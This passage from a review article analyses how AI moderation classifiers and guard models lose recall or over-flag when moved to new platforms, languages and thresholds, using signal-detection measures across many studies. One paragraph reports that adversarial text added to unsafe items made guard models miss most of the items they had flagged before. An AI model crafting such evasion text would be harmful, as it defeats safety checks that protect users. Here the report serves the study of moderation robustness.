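Guard models are trained on a much wider range of text than these classifiers were. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, computer code, cybersecurity and general regulation. (PolyGuard, without the hyphen, is an unrelated multilingual moderation model.) The team extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including Instagram's rules and the EU's AI Act. Language models with weak safety training then wrote items that break a given rule,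 some blatantly and some in veiled terms. Each unsafe item has a safe counterpart that keeps the topic and most of the wording but reverses the intent, for example by turning a threat into a warning about threats, so the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items.

On social media, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models have a "conservative bias" and "err on the side of caution", accepting misses to avoid false positives. If these averages are treated as the scores of one typical guard, they support this conclusion only in part, because most of the trouble is that the guards separate the twins poorly. On a balanced test, the averages imply that the guard flags about 20% of the safe items, which gives it a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.4. The positive c means that the guard is biased against flagging. But if the bias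 disappeared and d′ stayed the same, recall would rise only to about 65%, and the guard would flag about 35% of the safe items.

The models also varied widely around the average. WildGuard caught between 85% and 88% of the unsafe social media items, depending on the type of service. ShieldGemma's smaller version caught about 3%, and the first version of another guard, MD-Judge, caught about 1%. WildGuard's high recall came with many false positives. Its F1 scores imply that it flagged between 40% and 50% of the safe items.

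Some guards probably miss items because their training didn't cover the relevant rules. Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60% of the unsafe items on social media and 76% in cybersecurity, but under 4% of those based on the AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A general reluctance to flag would have lowered recall in every domain. The same explanation probably applies to differences between categories on one platform. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, a topic that few safety datasets cover. Across successive versions of Llama Guard, the score on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while the score on hate speech peaked with the third version and then fell. The misinformation gains seem to come from new rules in the training data.

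A guard's main type of error can change from one domain to another. WildGuard over-flagged social media posts, but in finance it caught 77% of the unsafe items with a calculated precision of over 95%. Llama Guard 2 missed almost two-thirds of the unsafe items written for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, but in finance it caught 83% of the unsafe items and flagged a large share of the safe ones. Each model used the same default decision rule throughout, so how cautious a guard is depends on the kind of text it is checking.

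Varying the thresholds would have separated bias from poor recognition directly, but Kang and colleagues used only each guard's final verdict. Several commercial guards return no scores, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the other guards' probabilities are calibrated. They could still have varied the thresholds for the open models, because this requires only that scores rank unsafe items above safe ones, not that they are calibrated.

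The items are also synthetic. If a generated "subtle" violation is so veiled that a human moderator would leave it up, the benchmark still counts a miss when a guard does the same. The safe twins make the test harder than ordinary traffic, where most harmless posts look nothing like a threat. Because the benchmark doesn't test each guard on data like its own training data, it can't show how much recall any guard lost by moving.

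Hostile users can also cause a shift. When Kang and colleagues added text designed to mislead guard models, IBM's larger Granite Guardian model missed 93% of the unsafe items it had previously flagged, while WildGuard missed 20% of those it had flagged.

### Unseen Reddit communities

Volunteers moderate each subreddit, a community on the forum site Reddit, under its own rules. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used real comments that moderators had removed or kept in 2016 and 2017. They fine-tuned small language models on seven subreddits and tested them on 30 others. In one version, each model specialises in one community, and in the other, each specialises in one type of rule violation. A weighting scheme combines the models' answers. For comparison, they prompted two of OpenAI's general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, without any training examples.

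| Model on the 30 unseen communities | Precision | Recall | Kept comments flagged (implied) | d′ (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.38 | 8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.44 | 12% | 1.0 |
| Community specialists | 0.60–0.63 | 0.66–0.73 | about 44% | 0.6–0.8 |
| Rule-violation specialists | 0.53–0.54 | 0.80–0.81 | about 70% | 0.3–0.4 |

GPT-4o's result is the clearest example in these experiments of high precision hiding low recall. The specialist models made the opposite error. Goyal and colleagues call them over-aggressive and recommend using the rule-violation version only to sort comments that a person will then review.

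The specialists score higher on F1, with 0.72 for their best version (built on a different small model from the ones in the table) against 0.52 for GPT-4o. But a model that flags every comment gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, so F1 favors models that flag more here. The implied d′ figures are rough because they come from averages over 30 communities, but they suggest that GPT-4o distinguished removed comments from kept ones at least as well as the specialists in the table, and that its F1 was lower mainly because it flagged too few comments. Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% to 7% of comments on Reddit break the rules. At that rate, GPT-4o's precision would fall to about 24% and that of the rule-violation specialists to about 7%.

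For some communities, no threshold would have worked well. On a version of the test in which moderators had removed 5% of the comments, the best community-specific models reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a subreddit about the video game Overwatch, but only 0.71 on one for Hillary Clinton supporters.

The moderators' decisions are an imperfect standard of harm, partly because many subreddit rules have nothing to do with it. The history forum r/AskHistorians, one of the seven training communities, removes jokes and answers that lack depth, and GPT-4o-mini's F1 there was 0.26, compared with 0.79 on a debating forum. A general model that leaves up a harmless joke is wrong by that forum's rules, but it has not missed harm. Moderators also overlook comments and disagree with one another, so some "false positives" may be comments they failed to remove.

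### Changing the definition of harm

Different definitions of harm could explain much of the lost recall. With newer models, researchers can test this by putting the target dataset's definition in the prompt. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) did so in *To Jev or Not?* with four English datasets, whose definitions can give the same post different labels. Dynamic excludes attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals as such, while MHS counts hostility towards anyone because of an innate characteristic. A post attacking men for being men can therefore be hateful in MHS but not in Dynamic.

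Paschalides and colleagues first repeated the older transfer experiment. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) between 0.80 and 0.82 on each dataset it was trained on. After training on MHS, it scored 0.273 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences of which 69% are hateful. A model that flags nothing would score 0.24 there, so DistilBERT must have missed almost all of the hate. After training on Dynamic, it scored 0.845 on the same test. Both Dynamic and HateCheck consist of text that people wrote to catch classifiers out, and neither comes from a social network. The datasets differ in source, style and annotators as well as in their definitions of hate, so Paschalides and colleagues rightly do not attribute these drops to the definitions.

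In the main experiment, seven models classified every text twice, once with the dataset's definition in the instructions and once without it. Six of them, including Jev, choose between set answers, and the seventh was trained to apply written policies. If a mismatch in definitions were the main cause of the errors, adding the definition should have helped nearly everywhere. It changed as many as 28% of a model's answers, but macro-F1 rose significantly in only eight of the 28 comparisons, fell significantly in eight, and showed no clear difference in twelve. The model trained to apply policies did worse with the definition on three of the four datasets.

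This does not rule out definitions as a cause, because a dataset's labels may not follow its stated definition. The instructions given to HateXplain's annotators are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues used a definition from an earlier project. A model could apply that definition perfectly and still disagree with the labels. Separating the effect of the definition from the effect of how annotators labeled the posts would require new human labels for the same posts under several definitions, which none of these experiments has.

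The similarity of definitions also predicted transfer poorly in the YouTube experiment. Shahi and Majchrzak asked 100 people to rate how similar the datasets' definitions were, and excluded ten who answered too quickly. The tweets about women and immigrants came from the dataset rated closest to the YouTube definition, and adding them cut recall from 0.73 to 0.38. The Gab dataset was rated the least similar, and adding it raised recall to 0.85.

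The form of a definition can matter as much as its content. Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and counted a text as hateful only if the answers met a fixed rule. Requiring several "yes" answers gives a model more chances to let a post through. Recall on HateCheck fell from 0.76 to 0.17 for one small model, Decider. Another, Laya, missed more hateful texts in Dynamic, mainly because it classified them as unintentional, though on HateXplain it did at least as well with one question and a retuned threshold. For the two general-purpose models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, recall rose and precision fell on Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain.

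### How often a move produces over-flagging

A rough way to classify the transfers is by whether precision or recall is higher after the move. In Larochelle and Khoury's grid of 56 moves between collections, precision was higher in 40, recall was higher in 14, and the two were equal in the remaining two. In Wullach and colleagues' experiment, precision was higher in eight of the ten moves and recall was higher in the other two. Older classifiers therefore under-flagged more often than they over-flagged.

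The count overstates over-flagging in some cases and misses it in others, because precision depends on how rare the harm is. Five of the 14 moves with higher recall were to a question-and-answer site where only about 6% of the messages were abusive, so even a modest false positive rate gave a precision of 0.3 or less. The false positive rate is a better guide. When Wullach and colleagues moved the classifier trained on racist and sexist tweets to Stormfront, its false positive rate rose from under 2% to about 22%, and the share of hate it missed also rose, to 42%.

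Newer models often over-flag. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 44% of the posts that weren't hateful. Many of those were offensive but not hateful by the dataset's standard, a distinction that was hard for every model in the study. One small model flagged nearly every comment in MHS. The best guard models on POLY-GUARD's social media items and the fine-tuned specialist models on Reddit also over-flagged.

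In the experiments that measured precision both before and after a move, it usually fell, and recall fell with it. This suggests that the models became worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, and that a misplaced threshold was not the only problem. The clearest case of high precision with low recall was GPT-4o on Reddit, but there was no score from an original platform or dataset to compare it with, and some of the posts it missed broke a forum's rules without harming anyone.

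## Experiments that move a model to a new language

The cleanest way to measure how a new language affects a model is to test it on the same posts in two languages. Most experiments instead compare a model's results on comments in one language with its results on different comments in English, or make no comparison. Many also publish only F1, which does not show whether the errors are false positives or false negatives.

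### Why harmful posts score lower

A model trained mainly on English may give an abusive post in another language a low score because the post contains none of the signs of abuse the model learned. Researchers attribute this to several features of other languages, but they have tested some of these explanations much more thoroughly than others.

One possible reason models do worse in a new language is that they split text into tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually a single token, but a rare word in a smaller language may be split into five or six fragments, each of which also occurs in harmless words. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a guard model trained on 13 languages to cover 100. On six machine-translated safety tests, its average F1 was 86.3 in English, 86.1 in Galician and 82.6 in Icelandic, although it was not trained on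 the last two. They attribute the lower Icelandic score to the language's many word forms, which break into many fragments. This is plausible but only a guess, since they didn't compare posts with more and fewer fragments, and poor translations could have the same effect.

In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), who work on moderation for the Singapore government, randomly changed capital letters, punctuation and spelling in comments written in Singlish. Singlish is the local English, which borrows from Chinese and Malay. The changes lowered the F1 of OpenAI's moderation model from 64.0 to 52.2. The meaning stayed the same, so the drop came from how the comments were written. Models usually split misspelled words into more fragments, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the drop.

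The best evidence concerns slurs the model does not know. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, compiled lists of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each term has an explanation of when it is offensive, because some terms are derogatory only in certain contexts. The Greek word for "sister", for example, can also mean "nun" or be a slur against gay men. A language model checks each tweet for attacks on a group without using the lists, and separately judges whether any listed term in the tweet is derogatory in context. The system flags the tweet if either check is positive.

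With a small open model, the lists raised recall on French tweets from 0.53 to 0.73, while precision fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. A second chance to flag raises recall by itself, but it would normally lower precision more than that. Telling the model to look for derogatory words, without giving it the list, helped only slightly. Some of the misses therefore came from gaps in the model's vocabulary. The problem also occurs in English, where the list raised the recall of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much larger model, by 13 points, compared with 5 points in both French and Greek.

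Code-mixing, or switching languages within a sentence, is often blamed for moderation errors but rarely tested. Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, names it as a difficulty of Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, but then strips all Latin letters from the test comments. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, deliberately left it out of their tests for Southeast Asian languages. Bansal and Mishra tested guard models on mixed-language chatbot attacks and found F1 scores from 53 to 93, but without the same attacks in a single language, the effect of mixing is unknown. Assoudi also has no test in standard Arabic, so the paper assumes without testing that dialect lowers performance.

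The targets of abuse also vary by country. Ng and colleagues asked experts in each country which groups its laws protect, and so included people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers in Thailand. They put the names of different groups into the same sentence templates, so that only the target changed. Models did well on religion and ethnicity and worse on disability, age and people living with HIV. On a second set of posts, which a language model wrote in a more colloquial style, F1 averaged 0.70 to 0.78 for religion and ethnicity but often fell below 0.60 for disability and HIV. The design isolates the effect of the target fairly well, but it doesn't show that the weakness is specific to these languages, because the same models might be equally weak on those groups in English.

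### The same comments in several languages

RabakBench, a test that Tan and colleagues also built, contains Singlish comments and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. OpenAI's moderation model had an F1 of 64.0 on the Singlish version and 7.4 on the Tamil one. An F1 that low means a recall of about 4%, unless precision was also very low. Two other systems did better in Tamil than in Singlish, with Google's Model Armor rising from 62.5 to 73.4 and Llama Guard 4 from 60.6 to 73.0, so the translations had not simply lost the abuse. It is therefore misleading to call Tamil hard for moderation models in general.

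Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every system in this comparison. A much lower threshold for Tamil might recover part of the loss for OpenAI's model, but they did not try one. Their own classifier, LionGuard 2, scored highest in Singlish, Malay and Chinese but only 66.6 in Tamil, below three competing systems.

Ng and colleagues translated 655 English templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and kept only the test sentences on which three native speakers agreed. They added an earlier set in Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. The gap between a model's best and worst language was 9 points of F1 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest of twelve models, and 19 points for SeaLLM, an open model built for Southeast Asia. Before further training, the open models were weakest mostly in Tagalog and Tamil. Ng and colleagues suggest limited training data as one reason, and the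 results for the open model Pangea give this some support. Its original training left out Tagalog, and it scored lowest in that language, but it gained 14 points after training on labelled Tagalog posts.

Those scores also reflect harmless text wrongly flagged as hate. The models did worst on sentences that quote or refer to hateful remarks to condemn them, which they flagged as hate. They also made errors on negated hate, such as a sentence denying that a group deserves contempt. In most of the languages, they made few errors on direct threats and slurs. The tests therefore show that the models react to hateful words in any language where they have learned them, and too often flag people who object to those words.

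Bansal and Mishra give another same-text comparison, using IndicSafe, a safety dataset annotated to reflect Indian norms. The larger version of CREST had an F1 of 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9, only slightly higher, on English translations of them. On tests translated from English into five other European languages, the small version of PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages, averaged between 84.7 and 86.6, and Llama Guard 3 between 82.8 and 84.1. Translated tests probably overstate how well these models perform, since an English threat machine-translated into Portuguese contains no Brazilian slang. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test built around particular cultures, Llama Guard 3 fell to 26.9, CREST's larger version to 56.8 and the larger PolyGuard to 75.7.

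### Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) report precision and recall separately in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*. They collected 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok, labelled them by hand, and asked four general-purpose models whether each comment was toxic. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.582. It wrongly flagged 86 of the 2,200 harmless comments but missed 962 of the 2,300 toxic ones.

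The study has no English comparison, but *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) comes close to providing one. It tested three of the same models with a similar prompt on 5,080 YouTube comments, overwhelmingly in English, of which 26% were harmful. In the table below, the d′ figures are calculated from the published counts, and "with description" means the prompt also included a short description of the video.

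| Model | Comments | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly English | 0.887 | 0.841 | 3.8% | 2.8 |
| | Balkan | 0.940 | 0.582 | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| | Balkan, with description | 0.938 | 0.692 | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly English | 0.767 | 0.875 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| | Balkan | 0.875 | 0.603 | 9.0% | 1.6 |
| | Balkan, with description | 0.856 | 0.785 | 13.8% | 1.9 |
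| Claude 3 Opus | Mostly English | 0.920 | 0.720 | 2.2% | 2.6 |
| | Balkan | 0.935 | 0.517 | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| | Balkan, with description | 0.897 | 0.626 | 7.5% | 1.8 |

Claude and Gemini have nearly the same d′ on the English comments, so they differ mostly in their criterion, with Gemini flagging comments more readily than Claude.

All three models had higher precision on the Balkan comments than on the English ones, but only because a larger share of the Balkan comments was harmful. If half the English comments had been harmful, GPT-4.1's precision on them would have been about 0.96. Recall was 20 to 27 points lower on the Balkan comments. The false positive rates of GPT-4.1 and Gemini were nearly the same on both collections, and Claude's was somewhat higher on the Balkan comments.

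This roughly matches Case B in the earlier worked example, so a lower threshold would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones. To catch 84% of the toxic Balkan comments, as it did with the English ones, GPT-4.1 would have to flag about 17% of the harmless comments, assuming the scores follow normal distributions.

It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from language, because the two collections also define harm differently. The English labels covered bullying, sustained harassment, severe insults and death-related threats. The Balkan labels also covered sarcastic jabs and demeaning jokes, which models often miss in English too. All three models missed mockery in the Balkan collection, and Claude failed to flag "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman comics. The broader definition of toxicity would lower recall even if the models handled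 Serbian perfectly.

### What a description of the video added

The Balkan annotators were familiar with the videos, but the models were initially given no information about them. All four models missed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" but flagged it when told that the video showed a Serbian politician struggling through an interview. Across all the comments, adding a short description of the video raised recall by 11 to 18 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, recall rose from 0.647 to 0.791, while precision fell from 0.818 to 0.796. With the descriptions, GPT-4.1 missed 254 fewer toxic comments and wrongly flagged only 19 more harmless ones.

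For three of the models, d′ rose by 0.2 to 0.3, so the description helped them tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Claude's d′ did not rise. Claude caught 252 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged 82 more harmless ones, about what a lower threshold would have done.

Context could also mislead the models. One commenter joked that a footballer should have received "veteran status" for a foul that stopped a counter-attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini flagged the joke only when given context about the match. In another case, the description of a video of a man throwing money in the street didn't mention his hairstyle, and the models misclassified several comments about his hairstyle.

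Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic wrote the descriptions for the 15 videos themselves, which no platform could do at scale, and they did not test automatic summaries. They also did not test descriptions on English comments, so the gain may have little to do with language. An English speaker who hadn't seen the interview would not find the question about a "sick person" insulting either.

### Moroccan Darija

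Assoudi compared three commercial systems with a classifier from Typica.ai on 638 comments in Darija, about half of them toxic. The moderation models of OpenAI and Mistral each caught about 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024 that followed a written prompt, caught 94% of the toxic comments, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 65% of the harmless ones. Its precision was therefore about 0.61, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's model.

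Neither OpenAI's model nor Claude separated toxic from harmless comments well, with a d′ of about 0.9 and 1.2 respectively. OpenAI's model tended to flag too few comments, and Claude too many. If Claude had been strict enough to flag only 16% of harmless comments, it would have caught about 58% of the toxic ones. Typica.ai's classifier caught 81% and wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless comments.

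Assoudi founded Typica.ai, so that result needs discounting. The test set mixes a public collection with the company's own annotations, and the winning classifier was trained on another dataset the company assembled. The classifier and part of the test therefore reflect one company's definition of toxicity, which includes obscenity and indirect insults that OpenAI's fixed categories may not cover. The general finding is easier to believe than the size of the gap. OpenAI's model had no declared support for Darija, and both it and Mistral's model missed a comment that called someone "neither a man nor a woman" and cursed whoever had raised him.

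### Greek and German: too many flags

A model can flag more harmless posts in a new language without missing more hateful ones. In the tests by Liartis and colleagues, the system that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 had similar recall in English, French and Greek, at 0.89, 0.91 and 0.92. Its precision was 0.92 in English and 0.96 in French but 0.75 in Greek. If half of the tweets in each language were hateful, it flagged about 31% of the harmless Greek tweets, compared with 8% in English and 4% in French. Claude's precision in Greek was 0.76 without the Greek slur list, so the list did not cause the low precision.

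Liartis and colleagues attribute the drop to Claude's weaker Greek, which may well be right, but the test tweets could also have contributed. The only Greek collection they found was labelled for offensive language in general, so its harmless tweets may include many plain insults that are easy to mistake for hate. Krikri, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to Greek, had higher precision (0.82) and lower recall (0.86).

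Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many news sites and platforms have used, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ran it on 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A platform that removed tweets above a fixed score would have removed about four times as many in German as in English translation.

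Translation can make a text less hostile, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Italian tweets went through the same software and their scores barely changed. The scores also look faulty. Among tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, more than 10% of the scores fell on a few values repeated to eight decimal places, while the scores from other countries formed a smooth curve. Nogara and colleagues looked for words or characters that might cause the spikes and found none. This points to a defect inside the model, which outsiders can't inspect.

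The experiment had no human labels, so we can't tell how many of the extra removals would have been wrong. Perspective gave ordinary German high toxicity scores but was still not good at catching German hate. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of antisemitism on Telegram in which replacing words with well-known antisemitic codes sharply lowered Perspective's scores.

### What a few hundred local labels do

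The most direct way to adapt a model to a new language is to train it on labelled posts in that language. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how many posts this takes in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They trained small language models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled tweets in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and repeated each run with ten different random samples. They first trained some of the models on 20,000 English posts.

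Most of the gain came from the first 200 labels. An Italian model with no English training went from a macro-F1 of 0.40 with 20 labels to 0.73 with 200, and then only to 0.79 with 2,000. Training on English first helped most when labels were scarce, and made little difference by about 200 labels. Performance improved with the logarithm of the number of labels, so doubling from 100 to 200 helped about as much as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000.

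Macro-F1 doesn't show whether the models caught more hate, and a second test gives reason to doubt that they did. Röttger and colleagues ran every model on functional tests from Multilingual HateCheck. The table gives the macro-F1 of a multilingual model that was first trained on English posts written to fool classifiers.

| Language | Hateful share of labelled tweets | Held-back tweets: 20 labels | 200 | 2,000 | Functional tests: 20 labels | 200 | 2,000 |
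|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 41.8% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 41.5% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

In Arabic and Hindi, more labels improved the model on tweets like those it had trained on but pushed it towards flagging nothing on the functional tests, where a model that flags nothing scores 0.23. These two languages had the smallest share of hateful tweets. A likely explanation is that training on the English posts, over half of them hateful, had made the model flag readily, and training on thousands of mostly harmless tweets then made it flag rarely. If so, changing the threshold could undo some of the damage, but the experiment didn't vary it.

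The origin of the labelled posts matters at least as much as their number. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on different material and tested it on Singaporean benchmarks. Its average F1 was 45.3 with public English datasets alone, 80.3 with comments from Singaporean forums alone, and 81.5 with both. Adding machine-translated posts made results worse on Tamil. A classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments cut that to 23.1. After reading the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that the language model had softened or mistranslated the abuse.

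Bansal and Mishra got a more hopeful result with related languages. A model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi tests, slightly above the 85.6 of a model trained on Sindhi. On Assamese it scored 83.9, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese. But software had translated both the training posts and the tests from English, so the experiment shows that the idea of a threat carries over from Hindi to Sindhi. No translated test could show whether insults native to Sindhi carry over too.

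Training a model on posts in the target language does not always improve its moderation in that language. Ng and colleagues trained nine open models on up to 5,000 social media posts per language. SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, rose from 58.4 to 74.0 in Tagalog, where it had been weakest. In Mandarin, most of the models got worse, and Google's Gemma fell from 77.0 to 65.0. Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings used in the Mandarin tests, such as characters split into their parts.

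## Experiments that change the threshold

Most experiments on new platforms and languages use one fixed threshold, so they give only indirect evidence of how much of the lost recall a better threshold would restore. A full answer requires measuring the same model's recall before the move, after it, and after resetting the threshold to give the old false positive rate. Researchers have mostly taken these measurements separately, and the largest study of thresholds across languages is not about moderation.

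### Retuning hate speech detectors

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors. The earlier paper had not stated its thresholds, so the new study inferred them from the old results, using the lowest score that had counted as hate and the highest that had not. It then chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each detector. These new thresholds varied widely between detectors and often differed from the old ones. The new threshold was much lower for BERT-HateXplain and much higher for text-moderation. Two teams can therefore report different recall for the same detector only because they used different thresholds.

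Retuning the threshold usually helps, but the gain can be small. When Paschalides and colleagues changed only the threshold, one model's macro-F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.718. By comparison, the small classifier in the same study had lost more than 50 points when it moved from social media comments to HateCheck.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. About half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets. The other half were scattered through the remaining 96.8%, so lowering the threshold to catch them would also have flagged a great many harmless tweets.

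### One threshold for 51 languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and asked models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity which of 59 things the user wanted. The models gave each option a probability. The software acted on the top option if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person. A moderation system that removes posts only at high confidence works similarly, except that posts below the threshold often stay up without anyone looking at them.

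For one request, "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's model chose the right option in all three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the software acted only on the English version.

Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. Coverage, the share of requests that the software handles by itself, was lower in every other language than in English for all three models. OpenAI's model handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. The error rate among handled requests was at most 8.2% in any language, so a company that checked only those requests would have noticed little of this gap.

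One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. On a smaller set of 150 requests, the lowest threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, and was 0.52 for English. A threshold of 0.9 was therefore much stricter than necessary in some languages and slightly too loose in others. But when Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold to each language on the larger set, coverage in English was still 17.3 to 18.9 points higher than the average of the other languages.

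Javanese shows why separate thresholds did not close the gap. At a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's model handled only 27% of Javanese requests and got 8.1% of those wrong, a higher error rate than in any other language. Meeting the 5% target required an even higher threshold, which cut coverage to about 10%. Low coverage alone, like a low flagging rate, therefore doesn't show that a threshold is too high.

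Some of the gap is reasonable, because the models were less accurate outside English and should have been less confident. Yao and colleagues removed this part by recalculating coverage as if 75% of answers were correct in every language. Coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher in English, so the models also had too little confidence in their correct answers in other languages.

These experiments tested how well models recognise what a user wants and, in a side experiment, how well they judge the relation between two sentences. They did not test moderation. Abusive posts add slang, disguised spellings and disagreement about what counts as abuse, so the gap for moderation could be larger or smaller.

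### Translating into English first

Yao and colleagues also had a language model translate every request into English before classifying it. At the 0.9 threshold, the gap on requests answered correctly in both versions shrank from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With OpenAI's model, coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, both nearly the same as in English.

Part of that gain came with more errors, with the error rate on the Swahili requests that OpenAI's model handled rising from 5.8% to 7.1%. When each language again had its own threshold for 5% errors, English's lead fell after translation from 17–19 points with all three models to 6.7 with Microsoft's, 10.8 with Perplexity's and 13.7 with OpenAI's. The improvement with OpenAI's model was small enough that it could be due to chance.

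The requests were originally English, so translating them back could have recovered the original wording, and 18% of the translations did match it. To check this, Yao and colleagues used requests written by native speakers of five African languages. Translation also raised coverage for these requests, from 60% to 78% with OpenAI's model and from 43% to 81% with Microsoft's.

Translation can remove the abuse that a moderation model needs to detect. Simple requests translate easily, but a slur may become a mild insult or disappear. Tan and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their Tamil translations, and Bansal and Mishra's guard model gained little from translation. Before relying on translation, a platform would need to measure recall on posts that people wrote in the original language.

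### Laya and Jev

Mazzoni and Failla (2026) studied operating points in moderation in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, and compared Jev, a commercial model, with Laya, an open one. System One Models read ordinary text and instructions, as chatbots do, but return a choice from a fixed list, a probability or a score instead of written text.

One test used 14,123 posts from HateXplain that its annotators had labelled either offensive or normal, leaving out the hateful ones. In one format, the models chose between the two labels. In the other, they gave the probability that a post was offensive, and anything above 0.5 counted as a flag. Mazzoni and Failla ran both formats with and without precedents, which were the five most similar posts with their correct labels. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

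| Model and format | Precedents | Precision | Recall | Normal posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, choice | No | 72.3% | 6.1% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Laya, choice | Yes | 48.4% | 71.4% | 55% | 0.4 |
| Laya, probability | No | 48.5% | 70.1% | 54% | 0.4 |
| Laya, probability | Yes | 42.5% | 98.4% | 97% | 0.3 |
| Jev, choice | No | 51.2% | 90.7% | 63% | 1.0 |
| Jev, choice | Yes | 57.1% | 78.0% | 42% | 1.0 |
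| Jev, probability | No | 49.0% | 94.4% | 71% | 1.0 |
| Jev, probability | Yes | 54.0% | 86.0% | 53% | 1.0 |

In the first row, Laya is extremely conservative, with fairly high precision and almost no recall. It has higher precision than Jev, but Jev was better at telling offensive posts from normal ones. If each model's scores for offensive and normal posts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the offensive posts would also flag about 28% of the normal ones with Laya and about 16% with Jev. A lower threshold could therefore restore most of Laya's recall, but it would flag more normal posts than most platforms would accept.

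Asking Laya for a probability instead of a choice raised its recall from 6% to 70% without giving it any new information. Laya also flagged over half of the normal posts, and its d′ fell slightly. Adding precedents had a similar effect. With both changes, Laya flagged 97% of all posts, and its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, close to the chance level of 0.5.

Jev's recall varied between 78% and 94% while its d′ stayed at about 1.0, so the format and the precedents only changed how readily it flagged these posts. On posts from Bluesky, another social network, precedents improved its judgement. When Jev chose between labels, its recall rose from 72.9% to 84.0%, its precision rose slightly, and its AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.936. Lowering the threshold could have raised recall but not AUROC.

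Precedents also helped Laya tell safe Bluesky posts from unsafe ones, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold didn't reflect this. In the probability format, AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.723, while accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5% because Laya now flagged most of the safe posts. A higher threshold would probably have made the precedents worth using.

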